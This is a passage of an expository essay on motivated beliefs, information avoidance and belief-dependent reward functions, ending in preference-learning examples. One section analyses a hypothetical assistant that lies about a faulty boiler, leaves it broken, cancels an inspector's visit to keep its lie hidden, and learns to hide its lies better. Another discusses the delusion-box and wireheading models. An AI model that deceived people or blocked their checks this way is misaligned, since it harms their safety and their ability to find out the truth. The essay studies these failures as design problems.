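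If payments for correct answers narrow the gap between the parties, some of the gap may have been cheerleading, because a wrong answer now loses money. But payments could also narrow the gap by leading people to examine the evidence more carefully, as they did in the dot task, or to make fewer careless mistakes. They may also weaken a sincere motivated belief, as Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts.

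If a partisan gap remains when people are paid for correct answers, it is more likely that they believe what they say, but the prize may still be too small. Thaler mentions experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues in which people gave up money to make a political statement, and therefore added another check by letting half of the participants revise their original guess after each message. A Bayesian who answered to support their party would already have given the party's answer the first time, and would have no reason to move further towards it after an uninformative message. But people followed messages that favoured their party more often than messages that didn't.

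A gap in beliefs that remains when people are paid for accuracy could still come from an honest mistake, since payment doesn't correct wrong facts. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study by Simmons and Massey in which prizes of up to $50 did not eliminate football fans' excessive optimism about their team. The fans may have been wishful, or they may have read more about their own team's strengths than about its opponents'. Payments are therefore most informative about motivated beliefs when the experimenter has also randomly assigned what people want to be true.

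Suppose someone offered the woman at risk of Huntington disease $100 for the correct probability that she carries the gene. If she changed her answer from one in ten to one half, she might have been hiding her real estimate to seem brave, or she might have since looked up the rules of inheritance. If she still said one in ten, her belief could be motivated or an honest mistake. To find out which, an experimenter would need to change how much she fears the disease without changing what she knows about it.

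### The designs compared

| Design | What the experimenter varies | Honest mistake it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening patterns (Engelmann and colleagues) | Which pattern may bring a shock or loss | Poor eyesight, or a habit of answering "left" | Whether slower, more considered beliefs behave the same way |
| Farmers and bakers (Mayraz) | Who gains from a high price | Misreading the price charts | Whether differences between sessions or hedging affected the gap |
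| Urns with unequal prizes (Barron) | Whether one urn pays more | General errors in using probabilities | What happens when evidence is ambiguous or people fear a loss |
| Rival explanations (Qiao) | Whether one urn pays more, when two explanations fit | Relying on one explanation and ignoring the other | Whether people really switch explanations |
| Trust in a source (Thaler) | Whether a message favours the person's party | Different starting beliefs, or reacting too little to news | Whether first guesses were well considered, and how strong the wish is |
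| Accuracy incentives | How much a correct answer pays | Carelessness, if the bias survives a large enough payment | Whether a surviving bias is motivated, and why a shrinking one shrank |

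## Why people turn down free information

The experiments above showed people evidence and measured how they interpreted it. In ordinary life, people can often protect a belief more easily by not looking at the evidence. Information avoidance means declining free information that could improve a decision. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, count a refusal as avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would turn it down even if it were free. Someone who skips a $300 test may fear the result or be unable to afford it, and she may tell herself the price was the reason even if she was actually afraid.

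In the standard theory, nobody would turn down free information for its own sake, because a person can always ignore what she learns. Let u(a, s) be what plan a is worth to her if the state of the world is s. Without information, she has to choose one plan for all states, and the best she can do on average is maxₐ E[u(a, s)]. If she learns the state first, she can choose the best plan for each one and gets E[maxₐ u(a, s)] on average, which is at least as high. For the woman at risk of Huntington disease, the two figures were 6 and 8, so the test is worth 2 to her as a guide to planning.

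Golman and colleagues make an exception for cases where ignorance gives someone a strategic advantage over other people. The case of the researcher who did better by forgetting her supervisor's criticism is similar, except that forgetting gave her an advantage over her own later self.

### What it costs to know

The standard theory leaves out how it feels to hold a belief. Let V(p) be the belief-based utility of thinking that one's risk is p. A test that gives a certain answer is then worth

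decision value + [p × V(1) + (1 − p) × V(0)] − V(p)

The square brackets contain her average feeling after the result, and the last term is her feeling before it. Köszegi used a trade-off like this in 2003 to explain why patients avoid doctors. In Brown and Walasek's description of it (*Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*), a patient who learns more can choose better treatment but may have to live with bad news.

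Here is the formula at p = 0.5 for three invented versions of V:

| V(p) | Feeling before the test | Average feeling after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10p² | −2.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| −10p | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −10√p | −7.1 | −5 | +2.1 |

All three women would feel equally bad (−10) if they knew they carried the gene and untroubled (0) if they knew they didn't. They differ in how they feel when they are unsure. The first woman can mostly put a 50% risk out of her mind. Bad news would make her feel worse by 7.5 and good news would make her feel better by only 2.5, so on average the result would make her feel worse by 2.5. The test is worth only 2 for her planning, so she declines it. She would accept if it were worth more than 2.5, perhaps because a treatment had become available.

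The second woman's hope and fear balance exactly, so she takes the test because it helps her plan. Most of the third woman's distress comes from having any doubt, and she would take the test even if it didn't help her plan. Dread of a disease therefore doesn't by itself explain why someone refuses a test for it. She must also find uncertainty easier to bear than an even gamble between the best and the worst news, or have a hopeful belief that she would lose by taking the test.

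### What people at risk of Huntington disease did

About 7% of the untested people whom Oster and colleagues followed took the test within ten years, and about 5% took it before they noticed any symptoms. The test was cheap, though not free. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with counselling. Only 20% of participants called the cost an important reason for not testing, and only 8% said the same of the time it took, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. The testing rate was 7% in Canada, where people at risk have less reason to worry about losing insurance, and 5% in the United States.

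Untested people's beliefs barely followed their symptoms. As their true risk rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, their average estimate of their own risk rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. As with retirement, people who were sure they carried the gene were more likely than non-carriers to divorce, have a pregnancy, make a major financial change or change their recreation, while untested people behaved like non-carriers. The result for pregnancy rests on very few cases. Untested people with the clearest symptoms showed some sign of moving towards the carriers' rate only for retirement.

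Testing became more common as risk increased, often after symptoms had worsened. Many people took the test when they had little left to learn from it. In a second dataset, 75% of untested people who had noticed symptoms later took the test for confirmation.

A curved V can explain some of this. With V = −10p², learning the result lowers expected V by 10 × p × (1 − p). This approaches zero as p approaches 1, so a person who is almost certain has little reason to avoid the result. But a curved V alone doesn't explain why people's beliefs are inaccurate, and it has trouble explaining why people at 90% risk plan as if they were healthy. Oster and colleagues calculate that for such plans to make sense without biased beliefs, a wrong plan would have to be at least nine times as harmful to a healthy person as to a sick one. But when they asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather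 retire too early or too late, the answers split evenly.

They prefer the optimal expectations model, in which a test takes away the freedom to believe something hopeful. Here is a simplified version with the woman's numbers. Suppose that without a test she believes she is free of the gene and plans a long career. If she is in fact a carrier, testing gains her 6, because she can retire early instead of falling ill in mid-career. But she then has to live with the knowledge, which costs her an amount D. If she is not a carrier, the test changes nothing. It is therefore worth

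p × (6 − D)

If D is 10, the test has negative value at any level of risk. If D is 5, its value is 0.5 when her risk is 50% and 0.8 when her risk is 80%. If the nuisance of the appointments outweighs any value below 0.7, she will put them off until her symptoms push her risk above 70%. This is consistent with testing rising with risk, and it doesn't require V to be curved. Someone who already knows she is ill has no hopeful belief to lose by testing, but explaining why she would get a confirmatory test requires another assumption, that proof of the disease has some use, for instance in a disability claim.

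In the model, a test result ends the false belief, but the brain damage that Klinowski and Paulsen describe may make it persist. In one study they cite, half of the known carriers who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at onset. But such damage can't explain why so few people take the test, because about half of all people at risk never inherited the gene and so don't have the damage. Even if everyone who took the test had been a non-carrier, only about one in seven non-carriers would have taken it.

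### Students who paid not to know

Refusing was free in the Huntington study, but in *Fantasy and Dread* (Ganguly and Tasoff, 2016), refusing a test cost $10. The study offered 194 people, mostly students, blood tests for two forms of herpes: type 1, which mainly causes cold sores, and type 2, which affects the genitals and which 93% of participants considered worse. Results were confidential, and the researchers drew blood from everyone so that nobody would refuse out of dislike of needles. According to WGBH's *Why we think ignorance is bliss even when it hurts our health* (2014), they planned to pour 10 cc of a refuser's blood down the sink in front of them.

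Across the whole sample, 6.7% gave up $10 to avoid the type 1 test and 11.9% to avoid the type 2 test. The more often quoted figures, 5% and 16%, appear to come from the half of the sample who made these choices before taking part in a different experiment. In both sets of figures, more people avoided the test for the disease they feared more. But about a quarter of participants gave up $10 to get each test.

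Some of the 25 people who paid to avoid a test may not have been avoiding the information, since 15 of them said in a questionnaire that they would like to know whether they had herpes. They may have misunderstood the choice, or wanted to find out at another time and place. Of the ten who said they would rather not know, nine mentioned stress or anxiety. Four also said that they didn't want to feel responsible for infecting other people, which is a different motive from dread.

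The other experiment concerned good news. Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014) describes two envelopes, one with a 10% chance of containing $10 and the other with a 10% chance of containing $100. Participants could open them for free about half an hour later, or pay 50 cents to open one immediately. Nearly 43% paid to open the $100 envelope early and about 17% paid to open the $10 one, although they could do nothing useful with the answer.

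Ganguly and Tasoff's third experiment gives weaker support. Participants said when they would want a test for a milder or a more frightening version of a made-up disease. Some would delay the test longer when the disease was worse, but about the same share would avoid it for both versions (16% and 15%). The choices were hypothetical, so participants had no real diagnosis to dread.

### Attention and the feeling of a belief

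The envelopes are a problem for the curved V. With V = −10p², finding out lowers expected V by 0.9 whether the risk is 10% or 90%, so a woman with this curve avoids an answer that will probably be good as strongly as one that will probably be bad. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, consider this an unrealistic feature of many earlier models. They note that the optimal expectations model does not have this feature because it gives up Bayes' rule, and that two other models, Köszegi's ego utility and Bénabou and Tirole's selective memory, predict avoidance specifically among confident people.

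Their own explanation uses a theory that Golman and Loewenstein had developed earlier, in which a belief affects people's feelings only as far as they pay attention to it. News draws attention to the belief it changes, so finding something out makes a pleasant belief more pleasant and an unpleasant one worse. A person's desire for an answer is

D = Σ π(A) × U(πᴬ, wᴬ) − U(π, w)

Here π is what she believes now, w is how much attention she pays to each question, and πᴬ and wᴬ are her beliefs and attention after learning answer A. U includes the value of whatever she can do with the knowledge. She seeks the answer if D is positive and avoids it if D is negative.

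In the straight-line case, thinking about her risk feels like −10p. Suppose her attention multiplies that feeling. Before the test, p is 0.5 and her attention is 1, so she feels −5. If any result raises her attention to 1.5, bad news feels like −15 and good news like 0, for an average of −7.5. Knowing therefore makes her feel 2.5 worse on average, the same as with the curve. If she instead has an even chance of a prize, and thinking about it feels like +10p, she feels 5 before the draw and either 15 or 0 afterwards, for an average of 7.5. Knowing now makes her feel 2.5 better on average, so she refuses the gene test but opens the envelope to see whether she won.

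In the theory, people pay more attention to a question when more depends on the answer, when something has just brought the question to mind, or when the answer surprises them. Surprise can be measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one, and it fades as the person adapts. Golman and colleagues add curiosity, an urge to settle any question on one's mind. Curiosity can lead even a frightened person to seek the answer if she can't forget the question.

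Five online experiments with 2,361 people supported these predictions. Participants were more eager to learn the answer to a riddle when it mattered more to them and when they had seen the riddle more recently. The same was true of their own test scores, which they also wanted to see more when they expected good news. Similarly, Eil and Rao had found that people whose early feedback about their intelligence or looks was disappointing were less likely to ask for the full results, and some paid not to see them. The information in the five online experiments had no practical use, which isolates the role of feelings well but doesn't show how often people turn down information they need.

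If surprise fades, the pain that people avoid may be brief. Brown and Walasek distinguish the moment of getting bad news from the years of living with it. Someone deciding whether to be tested for Huntington's disease may imagine hearing the result more vividly than she imagines her life five years later, when she would have adapted.

### Investors who don't log in

Share prices regularly bring investors good and bad news, and brokers record when investors log in to their accounts. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied daily logins in 2007 and 2008 and found that they fell by 9.5% after market declines. Economists call this the ostrich effect. It was stronger among men and wealthier investors, and people who showed it in 2007 tended to show it again in 2008.

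In the trading records, investors who logged in were generally more likely to trade after poor returns than after good ones. This is evidence against the idea that investors look less in a falling market because they have no reason to trade. Unlike other investors, people who held only bonds logged in more when the stock market was down, perhaps because they enjoyed seeing the losses they had avoided. Not looking isn't always harmful. Investors who looked less in falling markets also traded less in them, which may have saved them from selling in a panic.

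When the market falls, an investor still doesn't know how her own shares have done, so we can't tell from these logins whether she fears the news or dislikes thinking about it. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) used records from Barclays Stockbrokers' online platform to look at shares that people had recently bought. Buyers logged in more often if the shares had gained than if they had lost. They did so even on weekends, when someone who had logged in on Saturday could learn nothing new on Sunday. No version of V(p) can explain that second login, because the investor's belief is the same before and after it. After a loss, people also traded less in their other shares, and the drop in logins accounted for nearly all of this.

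In a follow-up experiment, investors received an email about how their largest holding had performed, then an offer of money to answer questions about it. They were 20.8% more likely to accept if the shares had risen. In further experiments, doubling the payment affected acceptance less than whether the shares had gained or lost, and offering new information about the shares had little effect. The experiments did not assign gains at random, so people with successful shares may differ in other ways, but the weekend logins support the same conclusion. Olafsson and Pagel found that people also check their bank balances less when they are in debt or short of cash.

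### Other reasons for not looking

Much ignorance comes from limited attention rather than feelings, since reading everything would take more time than it is worth. In a survey described in *Information Avoidance*, 18% of high-risk people who had taken an HIV test never came back for the result. Of those, 23% said they had been afraid of it, which is about 4% of everyone tested. Some of the others may have been afraid without admitting it, but they may also have forgotten or been busy.

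People also stay ignorant so that they can be selfish with a clear conscience. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, only 26% took it. In another version, the stranger's payments were hidden. Taking $6 was equally likely to hurt or help the stranger, and participants could find out which by clicking a button for free. 44% didn't click, and among all participants for whom $6 was the harmful choice, 63% took it.

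Wanting an excuse could explain why uninformed participants take the $6 more often than informed ones, but so could indifference or inattention. About a quarter of people seem to take the $6 regardless of what the stranger gets, so they have no use for the information. Others may overlook the button or not see why it matters. They have no reason to give up a dollar, since the stranger gets $3 on average whichever option they choose.

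*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) tested whether people avoid information in order to look or feel less selfish. It added versions of the game in which staying ignorant could not have that effect, and many people still skipped the information. Concern for one's image did increase avoidance, but by much less than earlier work had implied. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments of this type and found that 40% of participants declined to learn how their choice would affect someone else. Generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when everyone was told. Vu and colleagues think this is partly because some participants wanted an excuse to be selfish. Given Exley and Kessler's result, 40% is best read as an upper limit on the share who wanted one.

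The medical evidence is stronger, because Ganguly and Tasoff had removed the needle, the price and the chance of forgetting as reasons to skip the test. In their sample, 25 people (13%) paid to avoid a test, but only ten of them (5%) also said they would rather not know. Both figures leave out anyone who would have refused a free test but didn't want to give up the $10. For Huntington disease, which is far worse than herpes and has no cure, a majority gave the wish to stay uncertain as an important reason for declining the test. Fear is a better guess than inattention or a wish to be selfish for why the woman declines the test, but her refusal alone isn't enough to show whether she has a curved V, a hopeful belief to protect, or a reluctance to think about the disease at all.

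## Reward functions defined over a person's beliefs

Each of these explanations for the woman's refusal gives her beliefs a value apart from what happens to her. To represent any of them, a preference learner needs a reward function that takes beliefs as inputs. Most reward functions take only states of the world. They assign a number r(s) to each state s, and when a person is unsure of the state, they value her position at the average

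Σ b(s) × r(s)

where b(s) is the probability she gives to state s. With only two states, such as carrying the gene or not, this average is a straight line when plotted against her risk p, like the −10p of the woman whose hope and fear balanced exactly.

A belief-dependent reward, ρ(b), assigns a number to the belief itself, so its plot against the belief can have any shape. Only this kind of reward can describe the woman's distress, which followed the curve −10p².

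### Rewards for finding things out

Roboticists use belief-dependent rewards for machines that search or explore. They usually start from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, and chooses actions to earn the most reward over time.

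Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, pointed out that some tasks don't fit this model if rewards depend only on states and actions. A robot looking for a hidden object can work out where it is without ever seeing it, by searching everywhere else. The robot has succeeded because of what it now knows, so they let the reward depend on the belief. One of their examples is negative entropy:

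ρ(b) = log₂ N + Σ b(s) × log₂ b(s)

N is the number of possible states. With two hiding places, the robot earns 0 when it gives each a 50% chance, 0.53 when it is 90% sure of one, and 1 when it is certain. Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman (2023) note in *No Compromise in Solution Quality* that no average of state rewards can reproduce measures of this kind.

One objection is that information is only a means, so the reward should depend on what the robot does with it. Araya-López and colleagues reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, as in surveillance, where nobody knows in advance what will turn up. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) gives the objection some support. An agent that plans perfectly for ordinary rewards already seeks information when it will help. A bonus for information mainly helps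 agents that plan as if they would learn nothing later, and it can distract them from their task. The objection is weaker for people, because the woman's dread is unpleasant even if it doesn't affect what she does.

Araya-López and colleagues also proved that if ρ is convex, meaning that its plot curves upwards, then the total reward the agent can expect is also a convex function of its belief. Such an agent never loses by getting free information. They thought convexity was a natural assumption because their robots are supposed to gather information. But −10p² curves downwards, which is why a test can make that woman worse off.

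More recent methods can handle her too. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) requires only that a change in belief never changes the reward by more than a fixed multiple of the change in belief. This allows rewards for raising uncertainty, which engineers use to protect privacy. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered unlimited time spans only if rewards lost more than half their value with each step into the future, and Molloy removes that restriction. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) also allows sudden jumps, such as a reward that a robot earns only when its confidence about a visitor's location passes a threshold.

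### Games in which other people's beliefs matter

The robot's reward depends on its own beliefs, but people also care about what others believe. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological game theory, in which a player's utility can depend on beliefs as well as actions. Their opening example, quoted in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (2020), is of a woman deciding whether to send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. If she settles on flowers and he works this out, she would rather send chocolates, and vice versa. Her choice and his expectations are consistent only if she picks each gift with equal probability.

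In an ordinary game where one person chooses from a finite number of options, she always has a best option she can settle on. Changing how much she values flowers or chocolates therefore could not produce the same result.

Tipping is a simpler case. Suppose a taxi passenger feels guilty about tipping less than the driver expects, and each dollar of shortfall bothers her as much as losing two dollars. If the driver expects $5, her total loss, counting guilt in dollars, is $5 if she tips $5, $4 + $2 = $6 if she tips $4, and $10 if she tips nothing. She therefore tips $5, but would have tipped $2 if the driver had expected $2. A learner with data only on fares and tips would be unable to predict how much she tips.

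The original theory covered only the beliefs that players hold before the game begins. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended it to beliefs that change during play and to other people's beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor has diagnosed a serious illness in a patient who is anxious about her health. The most suitable treatment would reveal how ill she is. The doctor cares about both her health and her anxiety, so his choice depends partly on what each treatment would lead her to believe.

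What people find out afterwards can also change what they do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a model by Martin Dufwenberg and Martin Dufwenberg Jr. in which a man rolls a die in private and earns the number he reports, except that a six earns nothing. He doesn't mind cheating, but he minds if an audience thinks he has cheated. His utility is

reported number − θ × (how much the audience thinks he overstated it)

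If the audience will see the die, he reports honestly as long as θ is above 1. If it won't, he cannot always be honest, because an audience that expected honesty would believe a report of five whatever he had rolled. But if he always reported five, the audience would expect an average exaggeration of 2.5, and with θ above 2 he would do better to report a six, which earns nothing. So in equilibrium he lies some of the time. In ordinary game theory, what players learn after the last move has no effect on how they play.

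### An assistant that can repair or reassure

An AI assistant can face the same choice as the doctor. From its side, a person's belief is one more part of the world that it can change, like the temperature of a room. Suppose its reward is

R = u(s) + κ × v(b)

Here u(s) is the value of the state of the world, v(b) is how pleasant the person's belief is, and κ is the weight on pleasant beliefs. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (Yotam and Indelman, 2023) defines a robot's reward similarly, as a belief term plus a weighted state term such as the distance to a goal. That robot can improve its belief term only by making observations, whereas an assistant can improve another person's belief term by talking to them.

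Suppose a man rightly worries that his boiler is faulty, and the assistant can either repair it while he is away or falsely tell him it is fine. The repair is worth 6 with a penalty of 2, so it earns 4, and it doesn't ease his worry. The lie raises v by 5 with no penalty, so it earns 5κ. When κ is above 0.8, the lie earns more than the repair, so the assistant lies and leaves the boiler broken.

The threshold changes if the repair also affects how he feels. If it raises v by g, repairing earns 4 + κg, and for any g below 5 the assistant lies when

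κ > 4 ÷ (5 − g)

If hearing about the repair partly reassures him, g is 3 and the threshold rises to 2. If an honest report calms him as much as the lie would, g is 5 and lying is never the better choice. If the repair would alarm him by revealing how dangerous the fault was, g might be −3, and the threshold falls to 0.5. The doctor is in this position, since the right treatment would frighten the patient.

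The same reward gives the assistant a reason to keep him from finding out. Suppose it has lied, and an inspector is coming who would reveal the fault but not fix it. The visit would take away the 5 units of comfort, so when κ is 1, the assistant gains by cancelling it if doing so lowers the rest of the reward by less than 5.

All this assumes that the man believes what he hears. If he knew that κ was 1, he would realise that the assistant calls the boiler fine whatever its condition, and if he were a Bayesian, hearing it would not change his mind. The researcher who knew she tended to forget criticism discounted her memory for the same reason. The lie works on someone who doesn't know the assistant's reward or forgets to allow for it.

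A designer may need to do more than set κ to the weight the man himself gives to peace of mind. He could value a unit of comfort exactly as much as a unit of heating, which makes κ equal to 1, and still be angry to learn that the assistant had lied instead of fixing the boiler. In that case the problem is that v(b) leaves out something he wants, not that κ is too high.

### Four things a person may want

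A person may want a pleasant belief, an accurate belief, a pleasant belief that is true, or not to be misled. To write these as reward functions, let q be the probability the man assigns to his boiler being sound. Let s be 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty. Let m be 1 if the assistant has tried to convince him of something it thinks is false, or has given him fake evidence, and 0 otherwise.

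| What he wants | Reward |
|---|---|
| A pleasant belief | q |
| An accurate belief | 1 − (s − q)² |
| A pleasant belief that is true | s × q |
| Not to be misled | 1 − m |

The reward for a pleasant belief depends only on his belief. The rewards for accuracy and true comfort also depend on the state of the boiler. Whether he has been misled depends on what the assistant did, because an honest report and a forged one could lead him to the same belief about the same boiler. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's utility functions can represent that dependence too, since they take the whole course of the game as an input.

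Here are the rewards in five situations. In each one, the man ends up certain either that the boiler is sound or that it is faulty.

| Situation | Pleasant | Accurate | Pleasant and true | Not misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant repairs the boiler and tells him | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The boiler is faulty and the assistant says it is fine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The boiler is faulty and the assistant tells him | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
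| The boiler is faulty, he assumes it is fine, and the assistant says nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The boiler is sound and the assistant convinces him with a forged report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The silent assistant is a debatable case. If the man relies on it to report faults, its silence may mislead him as much as a lie would, and m should then be 1.

A learner could ask the man whether he would rather hear about a fault in the boiler or be falsely reassured. If he chooses reassurance, he wants a pleasant belief, but if he chooses the truth, he may want accuracy or may simply not want to be misled. Asking whether he would rather have the boiler repaired or hear a comforting lie reveals very little, because even someone who cares only about comfort and a working boiler would choose the repair.

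If he has only one of the four wishes, his answers to two other questions would show which one. The first is whether the assistant should correct a comforting mistake that he made on his own. He says yes if he wants accuracy, no if he wants a pleasant belief, and otherwise doesn't mind. The second is whether he cares, if the boiler is sound, that the assistant convinces him with a real report rather than a forged one. He cares only if he wants not to be misled. Real people probably want a mixture of these things, so a learner would need to find out how strong each wish is, for instance by asking what they would pay for it.

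Offering him a free inspection does less to distinguish the rewards. Suppose he thinks the boiler is equally likely to be sound or faulty. With the accuracy reward, he expects 0.75 without the inspection and 1 with it. With the reward for a pleasant belief that is true, he expects 0.25 without it and 0.5 with it, so he accepts in both cases. With either of the other two rewards, the inspection makes no difference to him on average. He would refuse only if the pleasantness of his belief followed a curve, like the woman's −10p². Her refusal of the gene test is therefore some evidence that she wants a pleasant belief, but no evidence about whether she would mind being misled, since she could decline the test and still be furious with a doctor who lied to her about the result.

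A learner also has to question the man either in advance or after he has learned the truth. In four of the five situations, he is sure that his boiler is fine and has no idea that anyone has misled him. If he rated the assistant at that point, he would give it the same score in all four, whichever of the four things he wanted.

Even then, the assistant could misread his anger. He may object to being misled, or only to finding out, much as the man with the die minds looking like a cheat. If the assistant learned to avoid his anger rather than to avoid misleading him, it would have a reason to hide its lies better.

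Designers could also go wrong by borrowing negative entropy, a reward used in robotics. It rewards certainty, which usually goes with accuracy in a robot that learns only from its own observations. But an assistant rewarded for the negative entropy of the man's belief would get the maximum reward for making him certain of anything. Rewarding accuracy avoids this, but it gives the assistant no reason to repair the boiler, because the assistant would get the same reward for telling him about the fault as for repairing it and telling him. Adding u(s) gives it a reason. If the weight on accuracy is too high, however, the assistant may spend time informing him that it could have spent on the repair, which is a version of the distraction that Wei describes.

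### The delusion box

An agent can also earn a reward by deceiving itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies idealised agents that can change their own inputs using a "delusion box". A reinforcement learner's utility depends only on its inputs, so according to LessWrong's *delusion box*, it would replace them with whatever input signals the highest reward, regardless of what happened outside. A heating system that earned its reward from a thermometer reading could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

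Ring and Orseau found that only an agent that seeks knowledge behaves entirely as expected. It gains nothing by entering the box, because its inputs would become less informative about the world. They also considered agents whose code the environment can read and rewrite. Under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. This makes sense because an agent that can give itself the maximum reward has little to protect except its ability to keep doing so.

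Bill Hibbard's model-based utility functions (2012) are meant to prevent this. The agent builds a model of the world from its observations and calculates its utility from the model rather than from the observations. A heating system of this kind would predict that warming the thermometer leaves the room cold, so it would assign no utility to doing so. The method depends on the model being accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but points out that an agent with an inaccurate model can make more basic mistakes, such as shooting itself with a pistol it has mistaken for a hair dryer.

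The woman at risk of Huntington disease resembles the agent in the box in that her comfort depends on her belief rather than on her genes. She has much less control over her inputs than the agent does, since she can refuse a test but cannot choose its result.

Hibbard's remedy would not stop the assistant from lying about the boiler. The man's belief is a real part of the world, and an accurate model predicts that a lie will make that belief more pleasant. The assistant isn't deceiving itself, and a better model of the man would only help it lie more convincingly.

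The principle behind the remedy is still useful. Hibbard's agent is rewarded for its best estimate of the room's temperature, not for a sign of that temperature. An assistant could likewise check the man's belief against its own best estimate of the boiler's condition, as the rewards for accuracy and for true comfort both require. A lie about the fault would then earn nothing from either reward, though the assistant might still tell him something false by mistake if its estimate was wrong.

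Deceiving someone else is in one way more dangerous than entering the box. An agent in the box has replaced its own inputs, so it may not notice that the house is on fire. The assistant can still see the boiler, the inspector's appointment and the man's growing suspicions, which helps it keep the deception going. The man also has to live in the cold house, although he never chose to enter a box.

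## What a preference learner infers from a wishful thinker

Suppose researchers discover a treatment for Huntington disease that is worth B to a carrier who starts it early, and a clinic offers it to anyone who tests positive. The test is free, but the effort of going to the appointments would lower the at-risk woman's utility by 1. For simplicity, assume the test has no other use for her. She refuses the test, and three preference learners use her refusal to estimate B.

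| What the learner assumes about her | What the test is worth to her | What her refusal implies |
|---|---|---|
| She has accurate beliefs and puts her risk at 0.5 | 0.5B − 1 | B is below 2 |
| She has made an honest mistake and puts her risk at 0.05 | 0.05B − 1 | B is below 20 |
| She puts her risk at 0.5 but dislikes knowing | 0.5B − 1 − 2.5 | B is below 7 |

The 2.5 is how much worse the result would make her feel on average if her distress followed the curve −10p².

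Each learner would try to help her in a different way. The learner that assumes her beliefs are accurate infers that she hardly wants the treatment, so if it managed her health insurance, it might drop the cover to save money. The one that assumes an honest mistake would send her a leaflet about inheritance and expect her to book a test, provided B is above 2. The one that assumes she dislikes knowing would look for a way to treat her without telling her the result. For example, if the drug is harmless to people without the gene, she could take it without being tested.

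Suppose that B is 5 and that she does dislike knowing. Dropping the insurance deprives her of a treatment worth 2.5 on average, and she learns nothing new from the leaflet. If the effort of taking the drug also reduces its value by 1, the drug without the test is worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 to her, so she accepts it. If she had instead made an honest mistake, the leaflet would correct it, but she would refuse the drug if offered only that. She would think her risk was 0.05, so the drug would seem worth only 0.25 to her, which is less than the effort of taking it.

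People's choices are also noisy. In the usual noise model with α set to 1, she refuses the test with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(value of the test)). If B is 5, that probability is 18% if she has accurate beliefs, 68% if she has made an honest mistake and 73% if she dislikes knowing. Her refusal is evidence against accurate beliefs, but it barely helps distinguish between the other two explanations.

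Watching her for longer would not necessarily fix a learner's wrong assumption. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that have unlimited data but are wrong about what a person expects her actions to lead to. They proved that such learners, using the standard models, are not guaranteed to infer a reward function with the same best course of action as the true one. Their test requires an exact match, and they expect small errors about the environment to do less harm, but the difference between 0.05 and 0.5 is not small.

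### When the belief depends on the reward

A learner that is unsure about both the woman's reward function and her beliefs can consider them together:

P(reward, belief | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward, belief) × P(belief | reward) × P(reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The usual models replace the middle term with P(belief), so knowing how much she dreads the disease doesn't help the learner infer what she thinks her risk is. For a wishful thinker, the learner has to keep the middle term. In the simplest case, her evidence and reward function completely determine her belief. Each reward function the learner considers then comes with its own belief, so the learner has to test the two as a pair.

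Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, use a rule of this kind, which they take from Caplin and Leahy's model:

believed probability of a state ∝ true probability × exp(ρ × payoff in that state)

The "true" probability is the Bayesian benchmark, and ρ measures how wishful the person is. A long career is worth 10 to the woman if she is healthy and 0 if she carries the gene. If ρ is 0.139, the rule multiplies her odds of being healthy by exp(0.139 × 10), or about 4. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so she believes she has an 80% chance of being healthy instead of 50%. She would put her risk at 0.05, as the second learner assumes, if ρ were about 0.29. Early retirement is worth 6 to her either way, so if she planned to retire early, the rule would leave her belief at 50%.

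Augias and Barreto also show that a wishful thinker behaves exactly like someone with accurate beliefs who values each payoff at exp(ρ × payoff). With ρ at 0.139, this second person values the long career at 4 or 1, for an average of 2.5, and early retirement at 2.3. She chooses the long career, as the wishful thinker does, but because she likes to gamble.

A learner could not distinguish the gambler from the wishful thinker using any record of their choices, yet they need different advice. The gambler knows her odds and wants the long career anyway, while the wishful thinker would do better on average by retiring early.

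The taste for risk a learner would infer also depends on what makes self-deception difficult. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, study a different family of assumptions about this difficulty, under which a wishful thinker acts as if she averaged only over her best prospects. If the woman counted only the best half, she would value the long career at the full 10.

### Why refusing may mean caring more

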